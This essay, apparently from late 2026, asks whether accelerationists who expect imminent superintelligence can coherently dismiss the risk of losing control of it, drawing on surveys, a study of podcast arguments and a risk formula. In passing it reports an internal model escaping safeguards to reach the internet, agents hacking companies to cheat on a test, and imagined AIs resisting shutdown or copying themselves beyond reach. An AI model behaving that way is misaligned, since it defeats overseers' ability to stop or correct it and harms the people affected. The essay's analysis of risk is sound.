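# Expecting Superintelligence While Dismissing Its Risks

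## What accelerationists and AI-risk sceptics each claim

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers, executives and politicians disagree about how soon anyone will build it and whether people could stay in control of it afterwards. These are separate questions, so people who disagree about the first can still agree that the risk of an AI catastrophe is negligible. Some believe this because they think superintelligence is far off or impossible, while others believe it even though they expect superintelligence within a few years.

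People who expect superintelligence soon need a theory of how it would behave, unlike people who think it is far off. They have to explain why humans will still be able to overrule machines that out-think every human engineer, strategist and hacker, or why it would not matter if they couldn't. Critics say that many accelerationists (people who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and who oppose deliberate slowing) expect superintelligence soon without giving such an explanation. Accelerationists differ in what they claim, so whether the criticism is fair depends on which of them it is aimed at.

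### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. A system would qualify if it could keep a firm's accounts, fix its software, draft its contracts and do most other desk jobs about as well as human staff. To be superintelligent, it would have to do better than the best accountant, programmer and contract lawyer at their own work. A person can therefore expect AGI soon and still doubt that superintelligence will follow.

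Definitions of superintelligence vary a little in strictness. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has described it as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", a stricter standard than "nearly all tasks". Outlook India reports in *Beyond Human Intelligence* that experts have not agreed on a technical threshold for its arrival, so two forecasters who name the same year may be predicting different systems.

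American officials who have spoken of superintelligence since September 2026 may not have been forecasting anything, because the Trump administration now prefers "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI in general. In October the president posted that the White House would consider anyone who does not use the term to be "THE ENEMY!", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026).

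In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does further research. For example, a model might find a better training method, which its developers use to train a successor that finds the next improvement sooner than the first model could have. AI systems already write code, run experiments and analyse results for their developers, but no AI has yet developed its own successor without people.

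Other kinds of automation are easy to mistake for recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs the next AI. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes how Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, designed quantum circuits. The model proposed a design, an automated evaluator scored it, and the model tried again with no human input between rounds. Some of the resulting circuits improved on published ones by a factor of ten or more, but the process did not change Claude itself.

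Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Suppose a shop owner who wants better service asks an AI to reduce customer complaints. If the AI hides the complaints form, it has followed the request literally without doing what the owner intended, and engineers would call it misaligned.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems. For example, a bank's managers might order a trading system to halt and find that it has copied itself to computers they cannot reach. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by Outlook India, treats loss of control as a possible risk if future systems learn to evade monitoring, pursue long-term plans and resist shutdown. The report's experts judge that current systems lack these abilities at the level required, and they disagree about how likely loss of control is in the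 future.

Misalignment and loss of control can occur separately. In September 2026 one of OpenAI's internal models got past security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The model had done something its developers did not want, but they could still stop it. Conversely, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have argued that even an AI designed to follow human instructions could become hard to control once people no longer understand its decisions. If an obedient system ran a national power grid by methods that no engineer could follow, nobody would have a basis for correcting it, and switching it off would cause a blackout. So an argument that superintelligence will be obedient does not by itself show that humans will remain in charge.

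### Who the accelerationists are

The term "accelerationism" is older than the current AI boom. In the 1990s, the British philosopher Nick Land and a group at the University of Warwick described capitalism as a self-driving process that would end with machine intelligence surpassing and eliminating humanity. Land thought people should speed this process up rather than resist it.

Effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc, took its name and much of its mood from earlier accelerationism but presented the prospect as good news. Four pseudonymous authors published a newsletter about it in May 2022. One of them, who called himself Beff Jezos, announced the movement on Twitter the same month, and *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that several users replied by asking what e/acc was. In July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a founding text for the movement,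 *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which starts from physics. In December 2023 it became public that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

The name is a hostile play on effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and counts AI catastrophe among its main concerns. In a public audio conversation in March 2023, transcribed on diyhpl.us as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalled that the founders "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and on people who, in his view, seek to control others' lives, and that they bonded over this. On this account, e/acc grew out of a quarrel about control and progress. Nothing in it suggests that the founders began by estimating how likely a catastrophe was.

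Investors made the "e/acc" label respectable in 2023, when Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan added it to their social media profiles. That October, Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which many readers took as a statement of the movement's views. In *The Stories We Govern By*, a 2025 conference paper, Oldenburg and Papyshev compared the manifesto with texts from two rival camps. They found that Andreessen presents technology as the answer to every material problem, markets as a discovery machine, and regulators and doubters as obstacles. Most e/acc supporters hold that the risk of AGI wiping out humanity is negligible. Many add that even if the risk were not negligible, free markets would handle it better than governments.

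Oldenburg and Papyshev place the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) furthest from Andreessen's camp on the danger of AI. MIRI's staff expect misaligned superintelligence to destroy humanity. Yet Andreessen and MIRI both recognise that AI could transform the world, as do the critical AI scholars, whom the paper represents through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). These scholars reject grand forecasts in either direction. They treat AI as something people can reshape or refuse, and they study present harms such as surveillance, biased systems and exploited labour. Their objection differs from that of capability sceptics, who doubt that superintelligence is near, possible or as powerful as others claim. Critical AI scholars also tend to favour regulation, so someone who does not fear an AI catastrophe may still want the industry regulated. The comparison rests on one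 text per camp, and individual members' views will differ from their camp's text.

Accelerationists have had unusual access to American policy since 2025. On the first day of his second term, Donald Trump repealed Joe Biden's executive order meant to guard against AI risks. David Sacks, an investor and co-host of the technology podcast "All-In", spent about a year as Trump's adviser on AI. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, writes that the agenda Sacks helped build rests on moving fast, clearing away regulation, and treating China, rather than AI catastrophe, as the overriding threat. In December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state AI rules.

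The White House wavered on this policy once, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials there in May 2026. They considered a 90-day government review of the most advanced models before release, but Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in their field. Sacks had left his post in March, but he co-chairs the president's science council, on which Andreessen also sits. In September, Trump and six companies signed a 308-word voluntary safety accord.

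This influence may have peaked. According to a partisan Freedom Bunker article, *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), Democrats won Congress in November 2026 and plan a series of AI bills, including independent testing of leading models. It is also unclear how much of the influence comes from e/acc as a doctrine, since a politician can oppose delay in order to stay ahead of China without having any opinion about superintelligence.

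### Three ways of dismissing a risk

People who say that accelerationists "dismiss the risk" run together three positions, and only one of them is open to the charge of inconsistency.

Some accelerationists put the probability of losing control of AI near zero, which is the standard e/acc view. Trump came close to this view in September 2026, when he told an "All-In" audience that fears of AI catastrophe were a "hoax". But "hoax" can mean either that the danger is unreal or that the people who warn of it are acting in bad faith.

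Others think the risk is worth taking. The e/acc founders debated AI safety on the podcast Moment of Zen in 2023, and the show notes list the claim that "Doomerism has an unpriced opportunity cost of upside" as one of the topics. This means that people who dwell on the danger fail to count the cures and wealth that would be lost through delay. A person can make this argument at almost any level of risk. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in ten can consistently want to go ahead if he values the benefits highly enough or thinks that stagnation is dangerous too, though his critics may call him reckless.

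Still others grant the risk but oppose regulation. In a May 2025 episode of "All-In", Sacks asked whether AI could grow beyond human control and cause widespread job loss. "These are legitimate things to worry about," he said, but he added that others had hyped the concerns far beyond the evidence. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a Freedom Bunker piece friendly to Sacks, quotes the episode. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for a body that would test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. He predicted that it would hand the race to China and entrench the largest companies. These objections are about regulators, and they could be right even if the danger were large.

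Sacks also shows how hard this sorting can be. In remarks that circulated on 1 December 2026, he said his biggest worry was a company training a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, which describes a way humans might lose control. Yet in September he had suggested that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned of catastrophe was "orchestrated", as *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* reported (Hallas, 2026). He may well think that the danger is real and that the campaign about it is dishonest, since these beliefs are compatible. But nobody can infer from such statements how likely he thinks the danger is.

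The charge of inconsistency therefore applies only to someone who expects superintelligence soon and also puts the chance of losing control of it near zero. It doesn't apply to capability sceptics, who consider the risk low but don't expect superintelligence soon, or to people who expect it soon and accept the danger as a gamble. Critics who quote an accelerationist's opposition to regulation have not yet shown that he both expects superintelligence soon and thinks the risk is near zero.

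### The forecast in late 2026

The expectation of superintelligence has moved into the mainstream. On 28 September 2026, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, together with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", or very rapid recursive self-improvement. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that they urged governments to act.

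"Superintelligence is arriving," Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November. According to *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), Wang no longer regards raw intelligence as the obstacle, but thinks AI models still lack specialised know-how, practical infrastructure and experimentation. He was responding to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Other mathematicians had not yet verified the proof, so the episode is better evidence of Wang's beliefs than of AI's abilities. Wang also denied that superintelligence was inevitable and found it hard to imagine people keeping control of fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement.

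Two companies acted on similar worries on 30 November. OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. They wrote that they would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its own future. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should lie or who would enforce it. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research on more capable successors, as a first step to slow recursive self-improvement.

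Executives have reasons to talk up their products. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace in September, some critics suspected them of courting investors before their companies' stock market listings. A six-week delay is a greater sacrifice than publishing a manifesto, but it does not show that the forecast is correct. In *AI #195*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who takes the danger very seriously, wrote in November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but might not.

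## Who expects superintelligence and who fears it

Critics who call accelerationists inconsistent say that people who dismiss the danger of superintelligence mostly do so because they doubt anyone will build it soon. If that is right, an accelerationist who expects superintelligence can't use the usual reason for dismissing the danger and needs another one. But his position is less unusual than critics suggest if many people have had other reasons all along.

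### Three pills and four positions

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *The Three AI Pills* that "sincere disagreements about AI are usually disagreements about future AI capabilities." He sorts people by how many of three "pills" they have taken. Someone who has taken the AI pill takes seriously what AI can already do. The AGI pill adds the belief that AI will soon do a great deal more, including most digital work. The ASI (artificial superintelligence) pill adds the belief that, within our natural lifetimes, AI will do approximately everything better than we can. This gives four positions, from no pills to all three.

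Mowshowitz considers only two of these positions reasonable, stopping at the AGI pill and taking all three, as he does. People who have taken no pill, he writes, judge AI by old memories of ChatGPT, or by an occasion when it sent them to a closed shop. People who stop at the AI pill, among whom he counts most economists and officials, treat today's weaknesses as permanent. He thinks stopping at the AGI pill is mistaken but coherent, as long as people who do so face up to consequences such as mass unemployment and cyberattacks, and write down what evidence would change their minds. He would give this view more weight if AI progress clearly slowed for a sustained period.

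Many people stop at the AGI pill because they think extra intelligence eventually stops helping. Mowshowitz quotes an exchange involving Dean W. Ball, a writer on AI policy who regards it as settled that AI can make mathematical breakthroughs and break out of test environments. Someone asked Ball whether a super-persuasive AI could get a high-speed railway built between San Francisco and Los Angeles for under $50 billion within ten years, and Ball said no. Mowshowitz says yes, although he adds that the AI would have to take over at least the government of California along the way. As Mowshowitz expects, the two men agree about what AI can do now but disagree about how much more it could achieve with greater ability.

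But his scale measures only expectations about capability, so it has no separate place for someone who takes all three pills and isn't worried. Mowshowitz writes that people who expect AI to change the physical world quickly "usually see great danger". When Sam Altman says that life will not change much after superintelligence, Mowshowitz treats this as an attempt to reassure an audience. The claim that sincere people disagree about capability therefore depends on who counts as sincere. If we discount everyone who expects superintelligence and stays calm as insincere, nothing could disprove it.

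It is fairer to ask separately whether a person expects superintelligence soon and what he thinks of the conditional risk, which is the probability of losing control of superintelligence if it is built. Suppose Anna gives superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving by 2040 but puts the conditional risk at 80%. Her total risk is the product, 4%. Ben is 95% sure that it will arrive by then and puts the conditional risk at 4%, so his total risk is also about 4%. They are equally worried, but news of a breakthrough in AI research should alarm Anna and barely affect Ben.

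### People who expect superintelligence and fear it

Several of the people building the most advanced systems say that superintelligence may be near and that it is dangerous. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He had come to think that companies must slow down as well as invest in safety, so that work on prevention can keep up. According to *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, an essay on the Noahpinion blog, he gave two reasons for his growing worry. The first was that a swarm of AI agents, trying to cheat on a test, had hacked companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The second was that AI might soon improve itself without human help. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the former head of DeepMind, quickly agreed with him.

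Amodei wants to pace development rather than end it, because he also wants the benefits. Alexandr Wang of Meta took a similar position in his November post announcing that superintelligence was arriving. He expected AI to become the greatest contributor to progress in nearly every field, but Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes his warning about losing control of a system "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He also wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Wang strongly believes that a good outcome is possible, but thinks it probably requires the whole industry to leave what he calls the "default path", so an accelerationist who quotes only his optimism misreads him.

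Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance above 10% within the next decade, and that Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable" on the BBC's Newsnight. Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off September's public argument. Coxon accused his former employers of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

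These are estimates of the risk of extinction, while the charge against accelerationists is about loss of control. Humans could lose control of AI and survive, so someone who gives extinction a 10% chance will usually give loss of control a higher one. He might not if he is mainly thinking of misuse, such as a terrorist using an obedient AI to design a virus. The figures are also total risks, so anyone who doubts that superintelligence will arrive in the period he has in mind must put the risk higher still if it does arrive.

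### The capability sceptics' case

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted AI doomsday scenarios in print since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On 20 September 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he wrote that such debates are a spectator sport and repeated his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous. He began with the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that consumes human bodies as raw material for paperclips.

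Alexander had co-written a more detailed scenario, "AI 2027", published in April 2025. "AI 2027" named 2027 as the single most likely year for its forecast, though its authors' median dates were somewhat later. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI appears to be aligned, cures most diseases, ends poverty, and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker (2026) quotes this ending at the start of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long reply published on 23 November.

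One of Pinker's main arguments is that an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and bad at others. He rejects the picture of intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. A system's knowledge is also limited by what it has been able to observe and test. For example, an AI could not discover whether a new drug damages the liver over ten years merely by thinking harder, because someone would have to give patients the drug and wait. If Pinker is right, the fact that machines keep getting cleverer is no reason to expect one that beats us at everything.

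Alexander replied to the letter that his case needs no theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that the method behind the improvement still works, and that it will eventually produce models more intelligent than us. He reminded Pinker of his earlier doubts. In 2022, when AI models failed at sums such as adding one trophy to two, Pinker guessed that larger models would still fail at them. In 2023 he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". GPT-4 could do the sum, and Alexander notes that an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

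Alexander also cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's finding that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in AI models' benchmark scores on subjects from grammar to software engineering. So a model that is better at one thing tends to be better at the rest. He concedes that AI is currently "spiky", with some abilities far ahead of others, but expects continued improvement to lift even the weak ones above human level. To mock the opposing view, he points to a 2017 joke paper arguing that machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions. A snake is long but not tall, but a cruise ship is still clearly bigger than a person.

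Alexander wins the argument about whether AI will keep getting better in general, since Pinker has predicted limits that models later passed. He answers Pinker's point about experiments less well. Ruan and colleagues' factor describes performance on tests that someone has already written and can mark, not how far a mind would get on questions that nobody can answer without years of data. One reader of Mowshowitz's essay objects more narrowly that AI will outdo us in mathematics and coding, where computers can generate endless practice material, but will improve slowly wherever data is scarce. AI would then fall short of superintelligence even though it kept improving.

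Pinker's case also rests only partly on doubts about capability. He thinks the paperclip story confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. Even if he gave up his views about intelligence, he could still say that a superintelligent machine would not want to rule us. He has admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them, but he still does not expect a catastrophe. He does take bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents that operate without restraints seriously, and he wants careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control to address them.

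Alexander and Pinker are closer on policy than their quarrel suggests. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, points out that both think AI is dangerous, both want it regulated and neither wants it banned. She also quotes Pinker's description of Alexander's probabilities as "moods with decimal points". Alexander has put the chance of extinction at one in five on one occasion and one in three on another, so the criticism is partly fair. But even a one in five chance is enormous, and giving no number instead of a vague one does not reduce the danger.

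Other sceptics doubt superintelligence but still distrust the companies pursuing it. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames the harm on the eccentric way a small group of companies pursues AI, and thinks innovation could continue with far less damage if they changed their methods. Accelerationists cannot claim him as an ally, though they too dismiss the prospect of an AI apocalypse.

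The Prospect article challenges the framing of the debate rather than arguing about probabilities, because boosters and doomers both proclaim the awesome power of the technology. It argues that the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions no one else can understand, and that journalists now accept what insiders say because they are insiders. This is a good reason to question insiders' authority, but it doesn't show whether their forecasts are wrong. The criticism also fits some insiders badly. Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers, so it seems unlikely that he was trying to promote a product.

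Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* calls runaway superintelligence a science-fiction trope and says that a realistic understanding of the technology doesn't support the fear that AI will surpass and destroy humans. But it also suggests that AI might produce a universal vaccine and help with asteroid strikes and climate change. It argues that independent experts should monitor, test and approve the most powerful systems, which is more regulation than many accelerationists would accept.

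A more moderate sceptic can agree about where AI is heading but doubt how fast it will get there. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" into three claims: AI will automate AI research within a few years, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each claim combines a prediction about what will happen with one about how soon. The sceptic could therefore accept that AI will eventually surpass us but expect this to take decades. Each year of rapid progress would slightly weaken their reasons for calm.

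### People who expect superintelligence and are not afraid

Critics say accelerationists expect superintelligence while dismissing its risks, but people who clearly hold this position are harder to find than one might expect. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, comes close. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk said Kaplan had sometimes argued that something like AGI may already exist, yet was far less worried than most about existential risk. Kaplan replied that he could not rule out AI wiping out humanity, but ranked it with the possibility of aliens landing tomorrow. He called it "a made-up risk" that people believe in because of films, and contrasted it with biological and nuclear war.

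Kaplan's view concerns AGI, which is a lower bar than superintelligence, so it may not be the view under attack, despite the resemblance. A machine that matches human staff at most desk work might be quite easy to supervise, since supervisors can check work they could have done themselves. To show that Kaplan is inconsistent, a critic would have to establish that he expects machines to go well beyond this level.

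The investor Clifford Sosin goes further and says that superintelligence has already arrived, and that it "turned out to be kind of incremental". He invites readers to talk to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, for an hour and then to their ten smartest friends. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, another Noahpinion essay, quotes him and agrees that AGI or superintelligence is "certainly here", although people still drive to work and get paid much as before. But a model can be better to talk to than ten smart friends without outperforming the best specialist in nearly every field. If Sosin means something weaker than that by superintelligence, nothing that has happened so far shows whether humans could control the stronger kind.

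The clearest candidates remain the e/acc supporters who put the risk near zero and also expect superintelligence within years. Many of them celebrate machine intelligence without saying when they expect it. Supporters who think it is centuries away can be calm now without contradicting their forecast, even though their slogans sound the same as those of people who expect it in 2028.

Nobody can place the American government on the grid with much confidence, though its position looks accelerationist at first sight. Trump signed September's accord on "Super Intelligence" while resisting calls to slow AI development. His administration uses the phrase for AI in general, so signing the accord does not commit him to expecting machines that surpass us. Neither his opposition to delay nor his "hoax" remark settles how dangerous he thinks such machines would be.

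Very few people in the grid think that superintelligence would be uncontrollable but that nobody will build it for a hundred years. Such people probably exist, but they have little reason to join an argument about what companies should do next year.

| | Thinks the conditional risk is high | Thinks the conditional risk is low |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects superintelligence soon** | Amodei, Wang, Hinton, Coxon, Hubinger, Alexander, Mowshowitz | e/acc supporters who forecast it within years; Kaplan and Sosin, if their weaker definitions count |
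| **Doubts that it is coming soon** | Few voices in the current debate | Pinker; the author of the Persuasion article |

"High" here means high enough to require action. Neither Amodei nor Wang gives a figure in these statements, and Wang thinks the danger depends heavily on what the industry does next.

### What the data say about the disagreement

Well-known people who write essays may not be typical of their side. The largest body of evidence on what AI researchers fear comes from a 2024 paper by Grace and colleagues, who surveyed thousands of them. According to *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, more than half saw a significant chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The median estimate was 5–10%, depending on the question's wording, and the average was 15–20% because a minority gave very high figures. Later, smaller surveys found similar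 numbers.

So concern about extinction was common among researchers two years before Coxon resigned. But we cannot place anyone on the grid from a single probability. A researcher who answers 2% may expect superintelligence soon and trust engineers to control it, or may think it will never exist. To test the critics' premise, we need to know the reasons behind people's answers.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for those reasons in the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of interviews with scientists, executives and other public figures. They took 493 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026 and used a group of AI models to break each guest's statements about AI into conclusions and premises. They sorted the premises into five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and value judgements. They found 87 optimistic and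 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk.

The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and found that one person could not hold both conclusions in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. In these pairs, they looked for "root" disagreements, which do not depend on any other disagreement. If speakers disagreed about everything equally, each type of premise would make up the same share of the roots as it does of all premises, but the two shares differed considerably.

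| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Mowshowitz is right that optimists and pessimists seldom disagree about values. Forecasts also cause more than twice as many disagreements as their number would suggest. But claims about cause and effect cause the most disagreements, and these include claims about what a powerful AI would do and whether anyone could contain it. The categories do not exactly match the two questions on the grid, since a forecast can be about either how capable AI will be or how well people will defend themselves against it. The figures are therefore evidence that the dispute is about more than capability, but they are not enough to determine exactly how much of it capability explains.

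In one of the pairs, the optimist accepts that superintelligence is coming. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, told Fridman that it would emerge gradually and that people would develop countermeasures along the way, as they have after earlier breakthroughs. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages from other AIs, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, answers in effect that permanent control is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. It would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, and a fatal mistake would leave nobody to correct it. Koçak and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions: whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether a population of well-behaved AIs could make failures recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures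 is any guide to a mistake that nobody survives. The first question is about capability, but it concerns how fast AI will improve, not whether superintelligence is possible.

The optimists' arguments vary in the same way. Ten speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Six arguments held that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to harm us, because people design it, whereas evolution shaped animals. Doubt about capability is a common reason for optimism, but these ten arguments account for only a small fraction of the 87 optimistic conclusions, even if some of the others also assume slow progress. Accelerationists who expect superintelligence within a few years cannot use the ten speakers' argument, but they can use the one about design, because it is compatible with rapid progress. The dispute is then over whether the design argument is true.

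The podcast is an imperfect sample because Fridman chose the guests, and some spoke in 2018 or 2019, when it was much easier to believe that there was no visible path to superintelligence. Guests who relied on that argument then may have abandoned it since, and may or may not have become more worried as a result. About three-quarters of the conclusions also required premises that speakers left unstated, and the analysis depends on AI models to supply them, although two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers.

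Koçak and colleagues compare their findings with an earlier project in which small groups of opposing experts argued about AI risk for months. Each side could draw out the other's hidden assumptions, so researchers did not have to infer them. The participants' views barely converged, even though they also disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect, rather than about morality.

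## The charge of inconsistency, written out as an argument

Accelerationists who expect superintelligence share that forecast with many of the people who fear it. So the two sides must disagree about what such a system would do, or whether anyone could stop it. An early version of this dispute began on 6 June 2023, when Marc Andreessen published the essay "Why AI Will Save the World". Gordon (2023), in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, reported the essay the next day as an attack on "doomers".

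### Patel's reply to Andreessen

Andreessen expected AI to give every child an "infinitely knowledgeable" tutor, provide military commanders with advisers that prevent needless deaths, and speed up science and the economy. *Marc Andreessen’s “Why AI Will Save the World”*, a hostile commentary from the same month as his essay, collects these promises. It also reprints a line that WIRED had picked out, in which he calls AI "highly likely to be the control layer for everything in the world". Yet he saw no danger of losing control of AI, writing that it is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology" (Andreessen, 2023).

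Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, replied in a post called "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI". He called it "obviously false" that people will have complete control over whatever they build, and said that Andreessen, as a hacker, ought to know this. He pointed out that the scientists who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want it to melt down. He also cited a lab leak in Wuhan, which is a weaker example because scientists still dispute where covid-19 came from.

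Chernobyl shows that people can own a machine, mean well and still lose control of it. This refutes the claim that such a loss of control can't happen, but not the claim that it is very rare, since most reactors never melt down. Patel therefore needed a reason to think AI is more dangerous than a reactor, and he gave one when he described AI as "potentially more powerful than any human".

Some of Patel's readers objected that Andreessen had promised AI that would augment human intelligence rather than exceed it. Others thought Patel had only taken Andreessen's promises seriously. Andreessen's recent statements support the reading that he meant augmentation. In Andreessen and Rogan (2026), *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, he describes AI more as a layer of "cognitive augmentation" than as a replacement for people. So he may not expect superintelligence in the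 strict sense, in which case the charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to him.

*Why AI may not save the world*, another reply to the essay, is by a private equity investor who is "MASSIVELY bullish" and thinks AI might let people live almost indefinitely. He shares Andreessen's optimism but finds the essay's treatment of the risks superficial.

### The premises

Patel was answering one essay. A general version of the charge, aimed at anyone who expects superintelligence soon and puts the risk near zero, would run like this:

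1. Someone will probably build superintelligence within years.
2. It would be better than its human overseers at the work on which control depends, such as finding flaws in software, detecting deception and planning ahead.
3. People cannot be confident of controlling a system that is better than they are at this work, unless they have a specific reason to expect success.
4. The accelerationist has no such reason, or none strong enough to make failure almost impossible.
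5. Therefore he is not justified in putting the chance of losing control near zero.

The forecast in premise 1 is the accelerationist's own, so he can't object to it. Premise 2 nearly follows from the definition of superintelligence. The phrase "nearly all cognitive tasks" leaves room for exceptions, and supervision might be one, but anyone who claims that it is would have to explain why.

Premise 3 is more open to dispute. People can often check an answer that they could not have found themselves, such as the solution to a sudoku. If overseeing a superintelligence were like that, its greater ability would matter less. But a sudoku has fixed rules and a visible grid, whereas a plan to reorganise a country's ports might have effects that the overseers would not think to look for. Ease of checking could be the kind of reason for confidence that premise 3 requires, but the accelerationist would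 have to show that the tasks he expects AI to do are easy to check.

Premise 4 is a claim about what particular people have argued. To establish it, critics have to examine those people's replies, not just point to how powerful superintelligence would be.

### Contradiction, incoherence and lack of support

A person is inconsistent in the strictest sense if he believes two things that cannot both be true, such as that a house is empty and that someone is asleep upstairs. "Superintelligence is coming soon" and "humans will not lose control" don't contradict each other. A laboratory might build a superintelligence in 2029 that does what it is told and lets its engineers switch it off. Critics may think this unlikely, but it isn't impossible.

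A person's probabilities can also be incoherent, meaning they break the rules of arithmetic. Suppose Carl says that superintelligence is 90% likely, that humans have a 20% chance of losing control of it if it arrives, and that the total risk of losing control is 0.1%. The first two figures imply a total risk of 18%, so at least one of the three must be wrong.

The usual way to show what is wrong with incoherent probabilities is to bet against them. Imagine that Carl will trade any bet at the odds he has stated:

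- He sells a ticket that pays £100 if humans lose control, for 10p.
- He buys a ticket for £20 that pays £100 if humans lose control and refunds his money if superintelligence never arrives.
- He sells a ticket that pays £10 if superintelligence never arrives, for £1.

Carl has accepted a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. He has spent £20 and collected £1.10. If superintelligence doesn't arrive, he gets his £20 back but pays out £10, so he loses £8.90. If it arrives and humans stay in control, he loses £18.90. If they lose control, the two £100 payments cancel out and he again loses £18.90.

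Few accelerationists make Carl's mistake, because few of them state all three numbers. Someone who says that superintelligence is 90% likely and that the conditional risk is about 0.1% is coherent, but he may have no good reason for the second figure. Similarly, a skydiver who is certain that an untested parachute will open breaks no rule of probability, but he is more confident than his evidence justifies.

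This last complaint is the one worth pressing against accelerationists. They have left out a premise that would take them from expecting superintelligence to dismissing its risks, such as "a superintelligence would have no aims of its own". If an accelerationist supplies such a premise and defends it well, the charge fails.

### The formula

To see how much work the missing premise has to do, we can divide the path to losing control into four steps:

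P(loss of control) = P(S) × P(O given S) × P(G given S, O) × P(F given S, O, G)

S means that someone builds superintelligence. O means that it gets wide power to act, whether people grant that power or the system takes it. G means that it pursues aims its overseers reject, and F means that their attempts to correct it fail. "Given" means that we estimate the probability of a step assuming the earlier ones have happened. The conditional risk is the product of the last three factors.

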